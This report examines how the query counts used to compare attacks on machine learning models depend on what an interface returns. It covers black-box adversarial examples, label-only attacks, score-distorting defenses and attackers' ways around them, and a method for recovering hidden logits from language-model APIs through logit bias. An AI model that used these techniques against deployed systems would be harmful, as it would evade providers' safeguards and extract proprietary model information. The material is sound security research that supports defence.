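# What should count as one query when comparing the cost of attacking machine learning models

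## What is a query, and why is attacker cost counted in queries?

Researchers who attack machine learning models mostly want to know how easily somebody else could do it, and they usually report the effort as a number of queries. A query is one input that the attacker sends to the target model, together with the model's answer. Sending a photograph and getting back a label counts as one query, and so does sending a question and getting back a page of text. Two totals are comparable only if the attackers got about as much from each query, and often they did not. Readers still tend to assume that a model is ten times as hard to attack if the attack took 10,000 queries rather than 1,000.

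This report discusses two kinds of attack, adversarial examples and jailbreaks. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) gets it wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce material its developer has tried to make it withhold. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a chatbot that censored a forbidden word in plain English but supplied the harmful information when the word was drawn with typed characters.

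### Attacking with the weights and without them

An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. The attacker can use the weights to compute a gradient, which lists, for each number in the input, how much the output would change if that number rose slightly. The gradient shows which changes to the input would do the most damage, and the attacker can compute it without contacting the provider.

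Black-box access means inputs and answers only. (NIST also recognizes gray-box attacks, in which the attacker knows, say, the architecture but not the weights.) A black-box attacker has no gradient and has to estimate one by asking. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did so by adding random noise to an image many times over and watching the score of the class they wanted the model to choose. Their estimate is

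gradient ≈ (1/σn) × Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

where x is the image, δᵢ is one of n random noise patterns, σ sets how strong the noise is, and F is the score that comes back. They used each pattern twice, once added and once subtracted, so that the difference between the two scores shows whether the pattern helps. Every F in the sum costs one query. If each estimate takes N queries and the attacker can afford L in all, the attack gets L/N steps: with a budget of 10,000 and 50 queries per estimate, the image can move 200 times before the budget runs out.

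The query is a natural unit for comparing black-box attacks because the attacker learns about the target by querying it, and a better algorithm needs fewer queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that earlier methods that estimated the gradient one coordinate at a time took on the order of millions of queries for a large image classifier. Their own method reduced that by two to three orders of magnitude.

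### Four kinds of answer

The formula above assumes that a score comes back. Many services return less than that.

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose a model with three classes is given a photograph of a cat and computes logits of 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 1 for dog. To turn these into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, here 4.17, so someone who sees all the log-probabilities can work out the differences between the logits but not the logits themselves.

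A language model does the same calculation with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its classes are all the tokens that could come next, and it repeats the calculation for each token it writes. The table shows, with invented numbers, what four interfaces might return for the cat photograph and for a short text prompt.

| Type of answer | A photograph of a cat | The prompt "The capital of Australia is" |
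|---|---|---|
| Full scores | cat 0.844, fox 0.114, dog 0.042 | a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them |
| Top-k scores, with k = 1 | cat 0.844 | "Canberra", −0.11 |
| Hard label | cat | "Canberra"; or, from a filter placed in front of the model, only "accepted" |
| Generated text | "A cat asleep on a sofa", if the model can write about images | "Canberra, which lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne." |

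Ilyas and colleagues found commercial examples of most of these in 2018. Clarifai's detector for unsafe images gave a probability for its single yes-or-no question, which amounts to full scores. Google Cloud Vision gave scores for some of the top classes, but the number of classes varied between queries and the scores did not sum to one. Google Photos gave an ordered list of labels without scores. Such a list gives less information than top-k scores but more than a hard label, and Ilyas and colleagues classified it as "label-only".

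The terms for these attacks are not used consistently. NIST calls an attack score-based when the attacker obtains confidence scores or logits, and decision-based when the attacker obtains only the final label. Ilyas and colleagues define "black-box" as access to the probabilities of all classes and treat anything less as a further restriction, while other writers use the word for any attack made without the weights. Two papers can therefore both report "black-box queries" when their queries return quite different information. This can greatly affect the count, since the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues took over two hundred times as many queries as their attack with full scores.

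### What goes in, what comes back, and what the provider keeps

A query to a modern language model involves more than a prompt and a reply, so it helps to describe it by what the attacker may send, what the attacker gets back, and what record the provider keeps. The first two make up the interface.

An attacker can send a language model settings as well as text. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, lists an option called logit bias, which lets the user assign a number between −100 and 100 to chosen tokens. The system adds each number to that token's logit before it picks the next token. Values near −100 ban the token, and values near 100 force it. Another option requests several responses to one prompt, though newer models reject it. An ordinary image classifier accepts only a picture and has no equivalent of either option.

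The API described on the same page returns the generated text, a count of the tokens used and, on request, the log-probability of each token in the reply. A user can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Individual models offer only some of these options. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use the log-probability settings only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Luna, the fast, cheap model in that family, allows that setting, but GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, does not. An attacker using the same programming tools can therefore get log-probabilities from one OpenAI model but not from another.

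Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service use Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* shows that this layer returns exactly one response per request and ignores both logit bias and requests for log-probabilities, so an attacker receives only text. A script that requests scores will mostly run without an error but receive none, so comparing two services by running the same code on both can be misleading.

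The record that a query leaves gets the least attention in published counts. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, though some approved customers can have their content excluded. Developers can also attach an identifier for each end user, which helps OpenAI connect requests from one person. Since June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for no retention. The stated reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's example is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Each variation might pass for an odd but harmless request, but hundreds of them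 in one log look like an attack. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years.

### What the count stands in for

The number of queries matters mainly for practical reasons. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) list why an attacker might have to limit queries: the provider charges for them and caps their rate, and a large number may raise suspicion.

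Fees are the easiest cost to work out. In 2018 Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so Ilyas and colleagues put the cost of a million-query attack at $2,400. If a provider allowed 60 queries a minute, a million would take about eleven and a half days from a single account. Exposure to the defender is harder to quantify because it depends on who checks the logs and what they look for.

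More queries take more time, but they do not always cost more money or raise the risk of detection. Suya and colleagues mention an attacker who has the target model on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave (a protected part of the processor) that hides the weights. This attacker can make unlimited queries without being billed or monitored, so a count of a million reflects only the time the machine takes to run.

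Queries became the standard measure partly because they are easy to count. The attacker's own program can keep the tally, and another laboratory can repeat the attack and check it, without knowing how large the target model is or what its provider pays to run it. Computation is the obvious alternative, but *Fair ASR* (2026) notes in its comparison of jailbreaks that outsiders generally cannot obtain the exact amount a closed model uses. A query count also keeps its meaning when prices change. It suited the research problem too, since NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge in making black-box adversarial examples. NIST adds that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but it does not specify what type of answer the model returns or what the attacker is trying to achieve, and both would change that figure considerably.

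A query count leaves out the work an attacker does without querying the target. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) notes that each step of an attack on a language model may also involve gradient calculations if the attacker has the weights, a separate model that writes the next prompt, and a judge model that grades the result. Suya and colleagues hold that the relevant cost is the total effort of completing an attack, which they admit is harder to count. Some real attackers also seem to care about total effort. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of the optimization methods whose queries researchers count.

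### The threat model around the number

A query count needs an accompanying threat model, which states what the attacker wants and knows, what they can access, and what resources they have. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023 and sorted them by four assumptions.

- Interactive access: whether the attacker can query the target at all before sending the final input. Someone who writes malware for a victim's scanner may have no chance to try it out first.
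- Answer detail: a hard label, top-k scores or full scores.
- Quality of auxiliary data: how far the attacker's own data overlap with the data used to train the target, from not at all to completely.
- Quantity of auxiliary data: whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

They treat pretrained models that the attacker can download as secondary to the two data questions, because such a model indirectly gives the attacker the benefit of its training data. The attacker can use the model as a surrogate, or stand-in for the target. An attack that works on the surrogate sometimes works on the target too, and then the attacker needs hardly any queries.

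Suya and colleagues showed how much the use of surrogate models can distort a comparison of query counts. ODS-RGF, a published attack that uses four surrogates, needed 1,242 queries on average and succeeded 97.7% of the time. The older Square Attack, which uses none, needed 2,317 queries and succeeded 100% of the time. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates, trying candidates on those first and querying the target only for the images that failed to transfer. Its average dropped to 117 queries, still with 100% success, although the target and the type of answer had stayed the same. ODS-RGF's lower query count had therefore come largely from access to four extra models rather than from more efficient use of queries.

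Suya and colleagues also found that only one of the surveyed attacks was designed for top-k scores, although they consider that the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed classifier. Much of the literature therefore counts a kind of query that many services do not offer.

The scheme is limited to image classifiers, so it does not cover generated text or options such as logit bias. It also has no category for the record that a query leaves. Its four assumptions omit the attacker's goal, which a fair comparison must also hold fixed because, according to the survey, causing any error at all is much easier than causing one particular error.

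### The model and the deployed system

Even when the threat model is written down, someone comparing two attack costs may want to know either how robust a model is or how costly a deployed system is to attack. The model is the set of weights. The deployed system also includes everything the provider has put around them, such as filters, the interface, rate limits, prices and people who read alerts.

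The number of queries an attack takes can depend on the safeguards around a model as well as on the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If a jailbreak took more queries against Fable, the difference would come from those safeguards. OpenAI also runs classifiers that review the output of its GPT-5.6 models as they generate it and can pause or block a reply. An outsider who receives a refusal may be unable to tell whether the model or a classifier produced it.

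To learn about robustness, a tester would want to remove as much of this as possible and give the attacker generous access. NIST similarly says that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against worst-case adversaries. A tester who wants to learn about the deployed system should instead leave everything switched on and attack through the interface that customers get. If a provider stops returning log-probabilities, attacks on its service may well take more queries, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

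The choice of unit depends on the question being asked. *Risk Under Pressure* counts computation because it is a basic property of the attack and does not depend on the hardware. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts dollars, and calculates the price of each test query from the tokens it uses and the provider's published rates. If a provider halved its rates, those queries would cost about half as much, but the model's robustness would not change.

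## How much more does a score tell an attacker than a label?

The earlier ratio of more than 200 label-only queries to one full-score query comes from a 2018 study in which Ilyas and colleagues attacked one image classifier through three interfaces. Each query sent a single image. Later work suggests that much of this gap was due to the attack methods of the time.

### One classifier behind three interfaces

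Ilyas and colleagues attacked InceptionV3, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. For each test photograph, they picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network choose it, changing each color value by at most 5% of its range. This is a targeted attack, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label.

| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries | Multiple of the full-score count |
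|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
| The top class only | 90% | about 2,700,000 | 234 |

The last column gives an exchange rate, the number of queries of one kind needed to replace one query of another kind. The rates are rough because the label-only figure comes from 100 photographs and the other two from 1,000, and because the success rates differ. An attacker who wanted 99% success from labels alone would presumably have needed a rate above 234 to 1.

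The two settings differed in the attack method as well as in the answers the attacker received. With full scores, the attacker starts from the original photograph and raises the target class's score from almost nothing. This doesn't work when the interface shows only the top class, because another class is on top and the target's score is hidden. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a photograph that the network already put in the target class. They gradually blended the original photograph into it, adjusting the image between steps to raise the target's score and keep it on top. The method also worked on Google Cloud Vision, which labeled an altered picture of skiers as a dog, though they allowed changes twice as large in that test.

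A model that returns only labels gives the attacker no score to raise, so the researchers made 50 copies of the current image, added slight random noise to each, and asked the model for all 50 labels. They used the share of copies that kept the target label in place of the score. An image well inside the target class keeps its label under almost any slight noise, while an image at the edge loses it about half the time.

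Each substitute score therefore cost 50 queries. Multiplying the 49,624 queries of the top-score attack by 50 gives about 2.5 million, which is close to the 2.7 million that the label-only attack took. Almost all of the difference between those two attacks could thus be the price of the averaging. The substitute is also imprecise: when the true share is one half, an average of 50 labels is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many labels. A cheaper way to get a number out of labels would lower the exchange rate without any change to the classifier. (Rebuilding scores that an interface withholds is also possible with some language models.)

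### Getting a distance out of labels

In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) measured how far an image has to move before its label changes, which gives the attacker a number to optimize. Labels themselves are hard to optimize because a small change to an image nearly always leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in.

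Let x₀ be the original image and θ a direction, which specifies how much to raise or lower each color value relative to the others. They defined

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. (For a targeted attack, replace "a wrong label" with "the target label".) The border where the label changes is the decision boundary, so g(θ) is the distance to the boundary in direction θ. A label jumps from one class to another, but this distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. The attacker can therefore estimate a gradient for it, much as one would for a score, and turn toward the direction in which the boundary is closest.

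The attacker can find the distance by binary search. Suppose the original image gets the right label and the image at distance 1 gets a wrong one. The attacker queries the image at distance 0.5. If its label is wrong, there is a boundary between 0 and 0.5, and if its label is right, there is one between 0.5 and 1. Each further label halves the interval again, so ten labels give the distance to about one part in 1,000. The averaging method of Ilyas and colleagues used five times as many labels to get a much rougher estimate.

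The attacker can often reject a direction without measuring its distance to the boundary. Say the best direction so far reaches the boundary at 0.40. To try a new direction, the attacker sends the image 0.40 away in that direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary there is at 0.40 or closer, so the new direction is at least as good and the attacker uses another ten labels to measure the distance. If the label is still right, the attacker drops the direction after one query. (This can occasionally discard a good direction, if the line crosses into a wrong class and back out before 0.40.) An attacker with scores who tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones also uses one query on each failure, so unsuccessful candidates take the same number of queries with labels as with scores.

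Cheng and colleagues used full distance measurements and averaged over 20 random directions for each gradient estimate, which still takes a lot of labels. They compared their method with the Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method that takes a random walk along the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the Boundary Attack used 220,144 queries to reduce the average change to 0.150, measured as the combined size of the changes to all color values. The new method reached 0.145 with 133,662 queries. On ImageNet, the new method reached 3.11 with 237,342 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 with 260,797. A white-box attack reached 1.94.

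These attacks were untargeted and used a different measure of how much an image had changed, so their query counts can't be compared with the 2.7 million of Ilyas and colleagues. But they show that two methods can get quite different results from the same kind of answer. The distance method also works on models without gradients. Cheng and colleagues used it on gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes only in steps, and found adversarial examples within 30,000 queries.

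### How far label-only attacks have caught up

Many later attacks still search for the closest boundary. RayS, from 2020, simplified the search by considering only directions in which every color value moves up or down by the same amount. It switches blocks of values between up and down, and keeps a switch if the boundary is closer in the new direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same objective. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports that its methods use queries more efficiently than 13 earlier ones, although one of its two versions also uses surrogate models.

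*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested targeted label-only attacks with budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, all less than a five-hundredth of the 2018 median. The paper's own method had the highest success rate of the six compared at every budget, on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. Even the best of the six may still fail on many images, so these results don't show that a targeted attack now needs 500 times fewer queries.

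Yuan and colleagues identify the search for a first usable direction as a major bottleneck. On ImageNet, a direction based on a random image from another class reached the target class only 0.52% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a direction based on an image from the target class. An attacker would have to try about 190 directions of the first kind to find one that works, but only about 10 of the second. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the rates were 21% and 39%. The number of labels an attack needs can therefore depend heavily on the number of classes and on whether the attacker has a suitable starting image, not only on how much a label reveals.

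Attacks that use scores now need fewer queries too. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran the Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. It fooled an undefended ImageNet network on 99.47% of photographs, with an average of 134 queries per success. Part of the drop from 11,550 queries comes from the easier goal, because this attack was untargeted. Still, comparing a label-only attack from 2026 with a score-based attack from 2018 would overstate how useful labels are to an attacker relative to scores.

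A fair estimate of how many labels are worth one score requires the best attack of each kind, run on the same task. Suya and colleagues come close to this in their 2023 survey. With a limit of 10,000 queries, they report a success rate of 20% for the best label-only attack and nearly 100% for attacks with full scores. Scores still had a large advantage, but we cannot convert these percentages into a ratio of queries without knowing how many labels the label-only attack would need to reach nearly 100%.

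### A richer answer cannot make the best attack worse

For any classifier, if an attacker can compute answer B from answer A without another query, the best attack that receives A needs no more queries than the best attack that receives B. This report calls this relation the dominance rule. It holds because the attacker can run the best attack for B on the interface that returns A, computing B from each answer and ignoring the rest. The attack then sends the same inputs and gets the same result.

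A full list of scores contains the top few scores, and the top score comes with the name of its class. If Q* is the fewest queries with which any attack could reach a given success rate on a given task, then

Q*(full scores) ≤ Q*(top-k scores) ≤ Q*(hard label)

The rule gives an order but not the size of the difference, which may be zero. It also does not apply when neither answer can be computed from the other. For example, an ordered list of five labels without scores does not reveal the top score, and the top class with its score does not reveal which class came second, so the rule cannot rank those two interfaces. It also assumes that the model, price and monitoring are the same for the interfaces being compared.

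Suya and colleagues obtained a result that at first seems to show that an attacker is better off without the score. Their survey contained only one top-k attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, so they built a second by adapting the Square Attack. They gave both attacks only the top class's score and allowed up to 100,000 queries for a targeted task. The adapted attack did much better than the older one and reached a success rate of over 30%, but SignFlip, a label-only attack, outperformed it over most of the query range.

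The comparison shows that the top-k attacks were weak. Anyone who receives a label with its score can ignore the score and run SignFlip, so the best possible attack on that interface is at least as good as SignFlip. This rule applies to the best attacks that could exist, but an experiment can test only those that somebody has invented. There was one earlier attack for top-k scores and dozens for labels, so the label-only methods' lead is not very surprising.

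Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *GSBA^K* that recent label-only attacks had become more efficient by exploiting the geometry of the decision boundary, which score-based attacks had mostly not done. Score-based attacks typically started from the original image and pushed toward higher confidence in a wrong class. *GSBA^K* instead follows the route of a label-only attack called CGBA, which searches for closer boundary points along a semicircle, and uses full scores to estimate the gradient at the boundary more accurately. Suya and colleagues, however, report that their preliminary attempts to use the extra score in a label-only attack were not straightforward.

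A published count for an interface that returns more than a label is therefore an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs. For a classifier that returns its top score, the estimate should be the lower of the best top-score result and the best label-only result on the same task. An exchange rate calculated from the top-score attacks alone could fall below 1, which would wrongly imply that an attacker learns less from a score than from a label.

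### What theory can say

Mathematicians have studied how many queries it takes to find the lowest point of an unknown function. An attacker who tries to minimize a classifier's confidence in the right class faces a version of this problem. Two results are especially relevant, but both depend on assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet.

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) compared queries that return a number with queries that return a yes-or-no answer. They assumed that the function being optimized is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount, and that its gradient changes gradually. The first kind of query returns the function's value at a point plus random noise. The second returns only which of two points has the lower value, and this answer is sometimes wrong, especially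 when the two values are close.

They found that the error remaining after T queries shrinks in proportion to 1/√T whether the answers are numbers or comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many queries in either case. The numbers have little advantage because they are noisy. If a value is uncertain in its second digit, the later digits are of little use, and a comparison can preserve much of the information that is still useful.

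The comparison in their theory resembles the one-label test of a new direction, which also reveals only whether one distance is shorter than another. Two methods whose errors fall at the same rate can still need different numbers of queries. Let d be the number of dimensions (for an image, the number of color values) and σ² the variance of the noise. Jamieson and colleagues proved that no method using T queries for noisy values can guarantee an error below about √(dσ²/T). The guarantee for their comparison algorithm is about √(d³σ²/T), ignoring constants and logarithms, so it needs d² times as many queries to reach the same error. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 color values, which makes that factor about 72 billion. The true difference may be far smaller, because this factor compares a lower bound on the error from noisy values with an upper bound on the error from comparisons.

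An ordinary classifier also returns the same scores each time it receives the same image, so there may be no noise to erase a score's advantage. If comparisons are equally reliable however close the two values are, the algorithm of Jamieson and colleagues converges much faster than 1/√T, and faster than any method can with noisy values. This is consistent with the dominance rule, because nobody can compute such a reliable comparison from two noisy values.

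*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) considers algorithms that receive exact function values. The functions are convex, so they may have kinks and flat stretches but no separate valleys, and their slope is at most 1. The paper proves that a deterministic algorithm needs about d² queries, up to logarithmic factors, to come within roughly 1/√d of the minimum, where d is the number of dimensions. If each answer also includes a subgradient, a version of the gradient that exists even at a kink, about d queries are enough. In 1,000 dimensions, that is a million queries with values alone and a thousand with subgradients, ignoring constants and logarithms. An algorithm that needs only about d² queries has been known since 1996, and the new proof shows that no such algorithm can do substantially better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof,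 and Kerger published a version checked in the proof language Lean.

For attacks, this is closer to a comparison of scores with white-box access than of scores with labels. It suggests that an exchange rate need not be a fixed number and can grow with the size of the input. But for a 299-by-299 image, d² is again about 72 billion, while Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with full scores. The theorem covers the hardest function of its kind and asks for a point close to the minimum. An attacker only has to get an image across a decision boundary, can use randomness, and faces a network that is not convex in the first place. So neither theorem supplies a number by which to multiply published query counts. (Measuring answers in bits of information is a different approach, with problems of its own.)

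### When the scores are wrong on purpose

Everything so far assumes that the interface returns the classifier's real scores, but a provider can distort them without changing the top label. Most users still get the answer they wanted, but the distortion misleads an attacker who relies on small changes in the scores.

A simple way to do this is to multiply all the logits by a random number before computing the probabilities, as in *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026). Javeri and colleagues tested the method with multipliers from 0.5 to 10. For the cat photograph in the previous section, a multiplier of 0.5 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.844 to 0.63, and a multiplier of 10 raises it to almost exactly 1. "Cat" comes first either way, but an attacker who slightly changes the picture can no longer tell whether the change or the multiplier moved the score.

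Other defenses deterministically alter the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. An untargeted attack tries to push the margin below zero. A 2022 defense called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, divides the possible margins into intervals and, in its linear version, reverses the order within each. With intervals of width 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise and undoes the step. But an attacker who notices the reversal can aim for higher reported margins instead.

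*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) introduces a distortion that is harder to reverse. It splits each interval into narrow bands. As the true margin rises, the displayed margin rises in every other band and falls in the bands between. With the settings from the paper's experiments, true margins of 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4 appear as 5.02, 0.45 and 4.88. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 4.6 to 4.5 sees a large improvement, but every smaller true margin in the same interval appears larger than 0.45, so the attack gets stuck.

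Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, allowing the Square Attack 2,500 queries per photograph. They also modified the attack to get around the defenses. The table shows the percentage of photographs that one of the networks, a WideResNet, still classified correctly.

| How the attacker used the scores | No defense | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
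|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept only changes that lowered the margin | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switched direction when progress stopped | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes kept changes that raised the margin, less often as time went on | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The model, the interface and the number of queries are the same down each column. Against linear AAA, the result changes from 73.4% to 22.2% because the attacker knows how to read the scores. The best tactic against the Dashed Line Defense was to accept some apparent setbacks, but it wastes so many queries that it did badly even with no defense. An attacker who does not know which defense is running would also need queries to find out.

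Fu and colleagues note that their defense has no effect on label-only attacks, since it never changes the label. An attacker can still read the true label off the distorted scores, so by the dominance rule the best attack needs no more queries than the best label-only attack. Distortion can therefore remove only the advantage that scores have over labels. Adding noise to the image before classification could disrupt both kinds of attack, but it also causes errors for ordinary users. In the same experiments, a defense of this type made the WideResNet misclassify 2.6% to 4.2% of the photographs it had previously got right, with no attack under way.

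Javeri and colleagues went further with a defense that calculates which way an attacker would want to move the image, then adjusts the returned probabilities to point in a different direction. It keeps the top label and limits how much the probabilities change. On CIFAR-10, it cut the 1,000-query success rate of one version of the Square Attack from 87.76% to 4.15%. Two attacks adapted to such defenses did better on ImageNet. The stronger one succeeded on 30.12% of photographs against this defense, compared with 40.53% against AAA and 36.19% against random logit scaling. The experiments included only score-based attacks, so they do not show when an attacker would do better to use only the labels.

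In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack averaged 466 queries per success without the defense and 21 with it. The average fell because it excludes failed attacks, and on most of the few images where the attack still succeeded, it did so almost immediately. The 22-fold drop therefore does not show that the defense made the classifier easier to attack.

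## Can a restricted interface be made to give the answers of a richer one?

An attacker who receives full scores can get the label from them, but one who receives only labels needs several queries to reconstruct the scores that a single query would have returned. Counting those queries is the most direct way to estimate how many label queries equal one score query, because it compares the two interfaces on the same task, learning a particular number, rather than comparing two attacks that may differ in quality.

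Suppose c queries to a restricted interface are enough to reproduce one answer from a richer interface. Any attack written for the richer interface will then run on the restricted one with c times as many queries. Together with the dominance rule, this gives

Q*(richer) ≤ Q*(restricted) ≤ c × Q*(richer)

So c is an upper bound on the exchange rate, and the true rate can be much lower if the attack doesn't need the whole answer. The 2018 label-only attack on InceptionV3 reconstructed the model's scores in roughly this way, but later label-only attacks worked without reconstructing them.

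Some language models allow a far more exact reconstruction, because their interfaces let the user change the scores before the answer comes back.

### Bringing hidden scores into view

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) wanted to copy the last layer of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They needed the logit of every token for many different prompts. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, from a vocabulary that can contain about 100,000. But it also let users add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens at a time, and a large enough bias pushes any token into the top five.

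The log-probability that then appears is not the original one, since raising one token lowers the probability of all the others. Carlini and colleagues got around this with a reference token, R, which is the model's first choice when there is no bias. Let zᵢ be the logit of the token they wanted to know about, z_R the logit of the reference token, and B the bias added to token i. The interface returns two log-probabilities:

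yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log S

y_R = z_R − log S

Here S is the sum of *e* raised to each logit, after the bias. The attacker doesn't know S, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

An attacker can calculate the gap between a hidden token's logit and the top token's from the bias they add and the two log-probabilities the interface returns. Take a toy model with three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", whose logits are 4, 2 and 1, and an interface that returns log-probabilities for only the top two. "Melbourne" is normally hidden. Adding a bias of 10 raises its logit to 11, and the interface returns −0.001 for "Melbourne" and −7.001 for "Canberra". The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias gives −3, which is the original gap between their logits (1 − 4).

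When the interface shows five tokens per query, one is the reference token and four are new, so each logit takes a quarter of a query. Carlini and colleagues compared this method with five others. Bits of precision measure how closely the recovered logits match the true ones, and each additional bit halves the error.

| What the interface returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
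|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 log-probabilities | Reference token plus four others | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top 5 log-probabilities | Five tokens at once, no reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Top log-probability | Lower one token slightly, watch the top one | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Search on many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Chosen token only | The same, with better-chosen biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

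The second method drops the reference token and solves five equations for five unknowns, so in theory it needs the fewest queries, at a fifth of a query per logit. But with a large bias, the five visible probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, and the solution depends on the tiny remainder. Rounding errors overwhelm that remainder, so the attacker has to repeat queries with different biases and still gets a worse result.

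For the third method, Carlini and colleagues imagined a provider that shows only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1 or none. Applying the −1 bias to another token makes the top token slightly more likely, and the other token's probability can be calculated from the size of the change. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top log-probability moves by only about 0.0000006, which explains the poor precision. This row combines a less informative answer with a much weaker bias, so the step from 0.25 to 1.0 can't be attributed solely to showing one score instead of five.

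In the last three rows, the attacker sees no scores. They run the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the token with the highest logit. A binary search then finds the smallest bias that makes a token replace the one the model would otherwise pick. The better methods add biases to many tokens in one query. The token the model returns must have a biased logit at least as high as every other token's, so one answer gives hundreds of comparisons. These comparisons are most useful when each token is about equally likely to be returned, and the last method chooses its biases to make that so.

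### How firm is the fifteenfold gap?

The best method that uses log-probabilities takes 0.25 queries per logit, and the best method without them takes 3.7, about 15 times as many. This ratio doesn't account for precision, which is 23 bits for the first method (an error of about one part in 8 million) and 18 bits for the second (about one part in 260,000).

Carlini and colleagues also calculated that any method that uses only the chosen token and can bias 300 tokens at a time needs at least 1.53 queries per logit for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. Dividing by the log-probability method's 0.25 queries per logit gives an exchange rate of at least 6 for 6 bits and at least 14 for 23 bits. The rate depends on the precision because the log-probability method gives 23 bits even when the attacker needs fewer.

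This makes the figure much firmer than the ratio of 234 between full scores and labels on InceptionV3, which a better label-only attack could have lowered. But the minimum assumes that logits are spread evenly over a range of 100. Real logits probably bunch together, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, and a method that exploited this might get below 3.57.

A query can also return scores at more than one position. For their attack on OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues used biases to make the model write the same token over and over, and read four new logits at each step. If the model writes ten tokens, the cost drops from 0.25 queries per logit to 0.025. The ten steps count as ten different prompts, since each has one more token in front of it, but the attack needed many prompts anyway. (It also needed more tokens per query, and OpenAI charges by the token.)

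### One token, all tokens, and the next million prompts

All these rates are per logit, and the number of logits an attacker needs depends on the attack. To make a model begin its reply with a particular word, an attacker may need only that word's logit, which takes one query with five log-probabilities and a logit bias, the same as with full scores. An attack that needs logits for the whole vocabulary requires tens of thousands of them.

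Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated how many calls it takes to get one full set of scores from a model resembling OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If each call returns the top five log-probabilities and reveals the scores of five tokens, it takes 20,000 calls. They had the same rounding problem as Carlini and colleagues, and their stable version, which uses a reference token, takes 25,000 calls.

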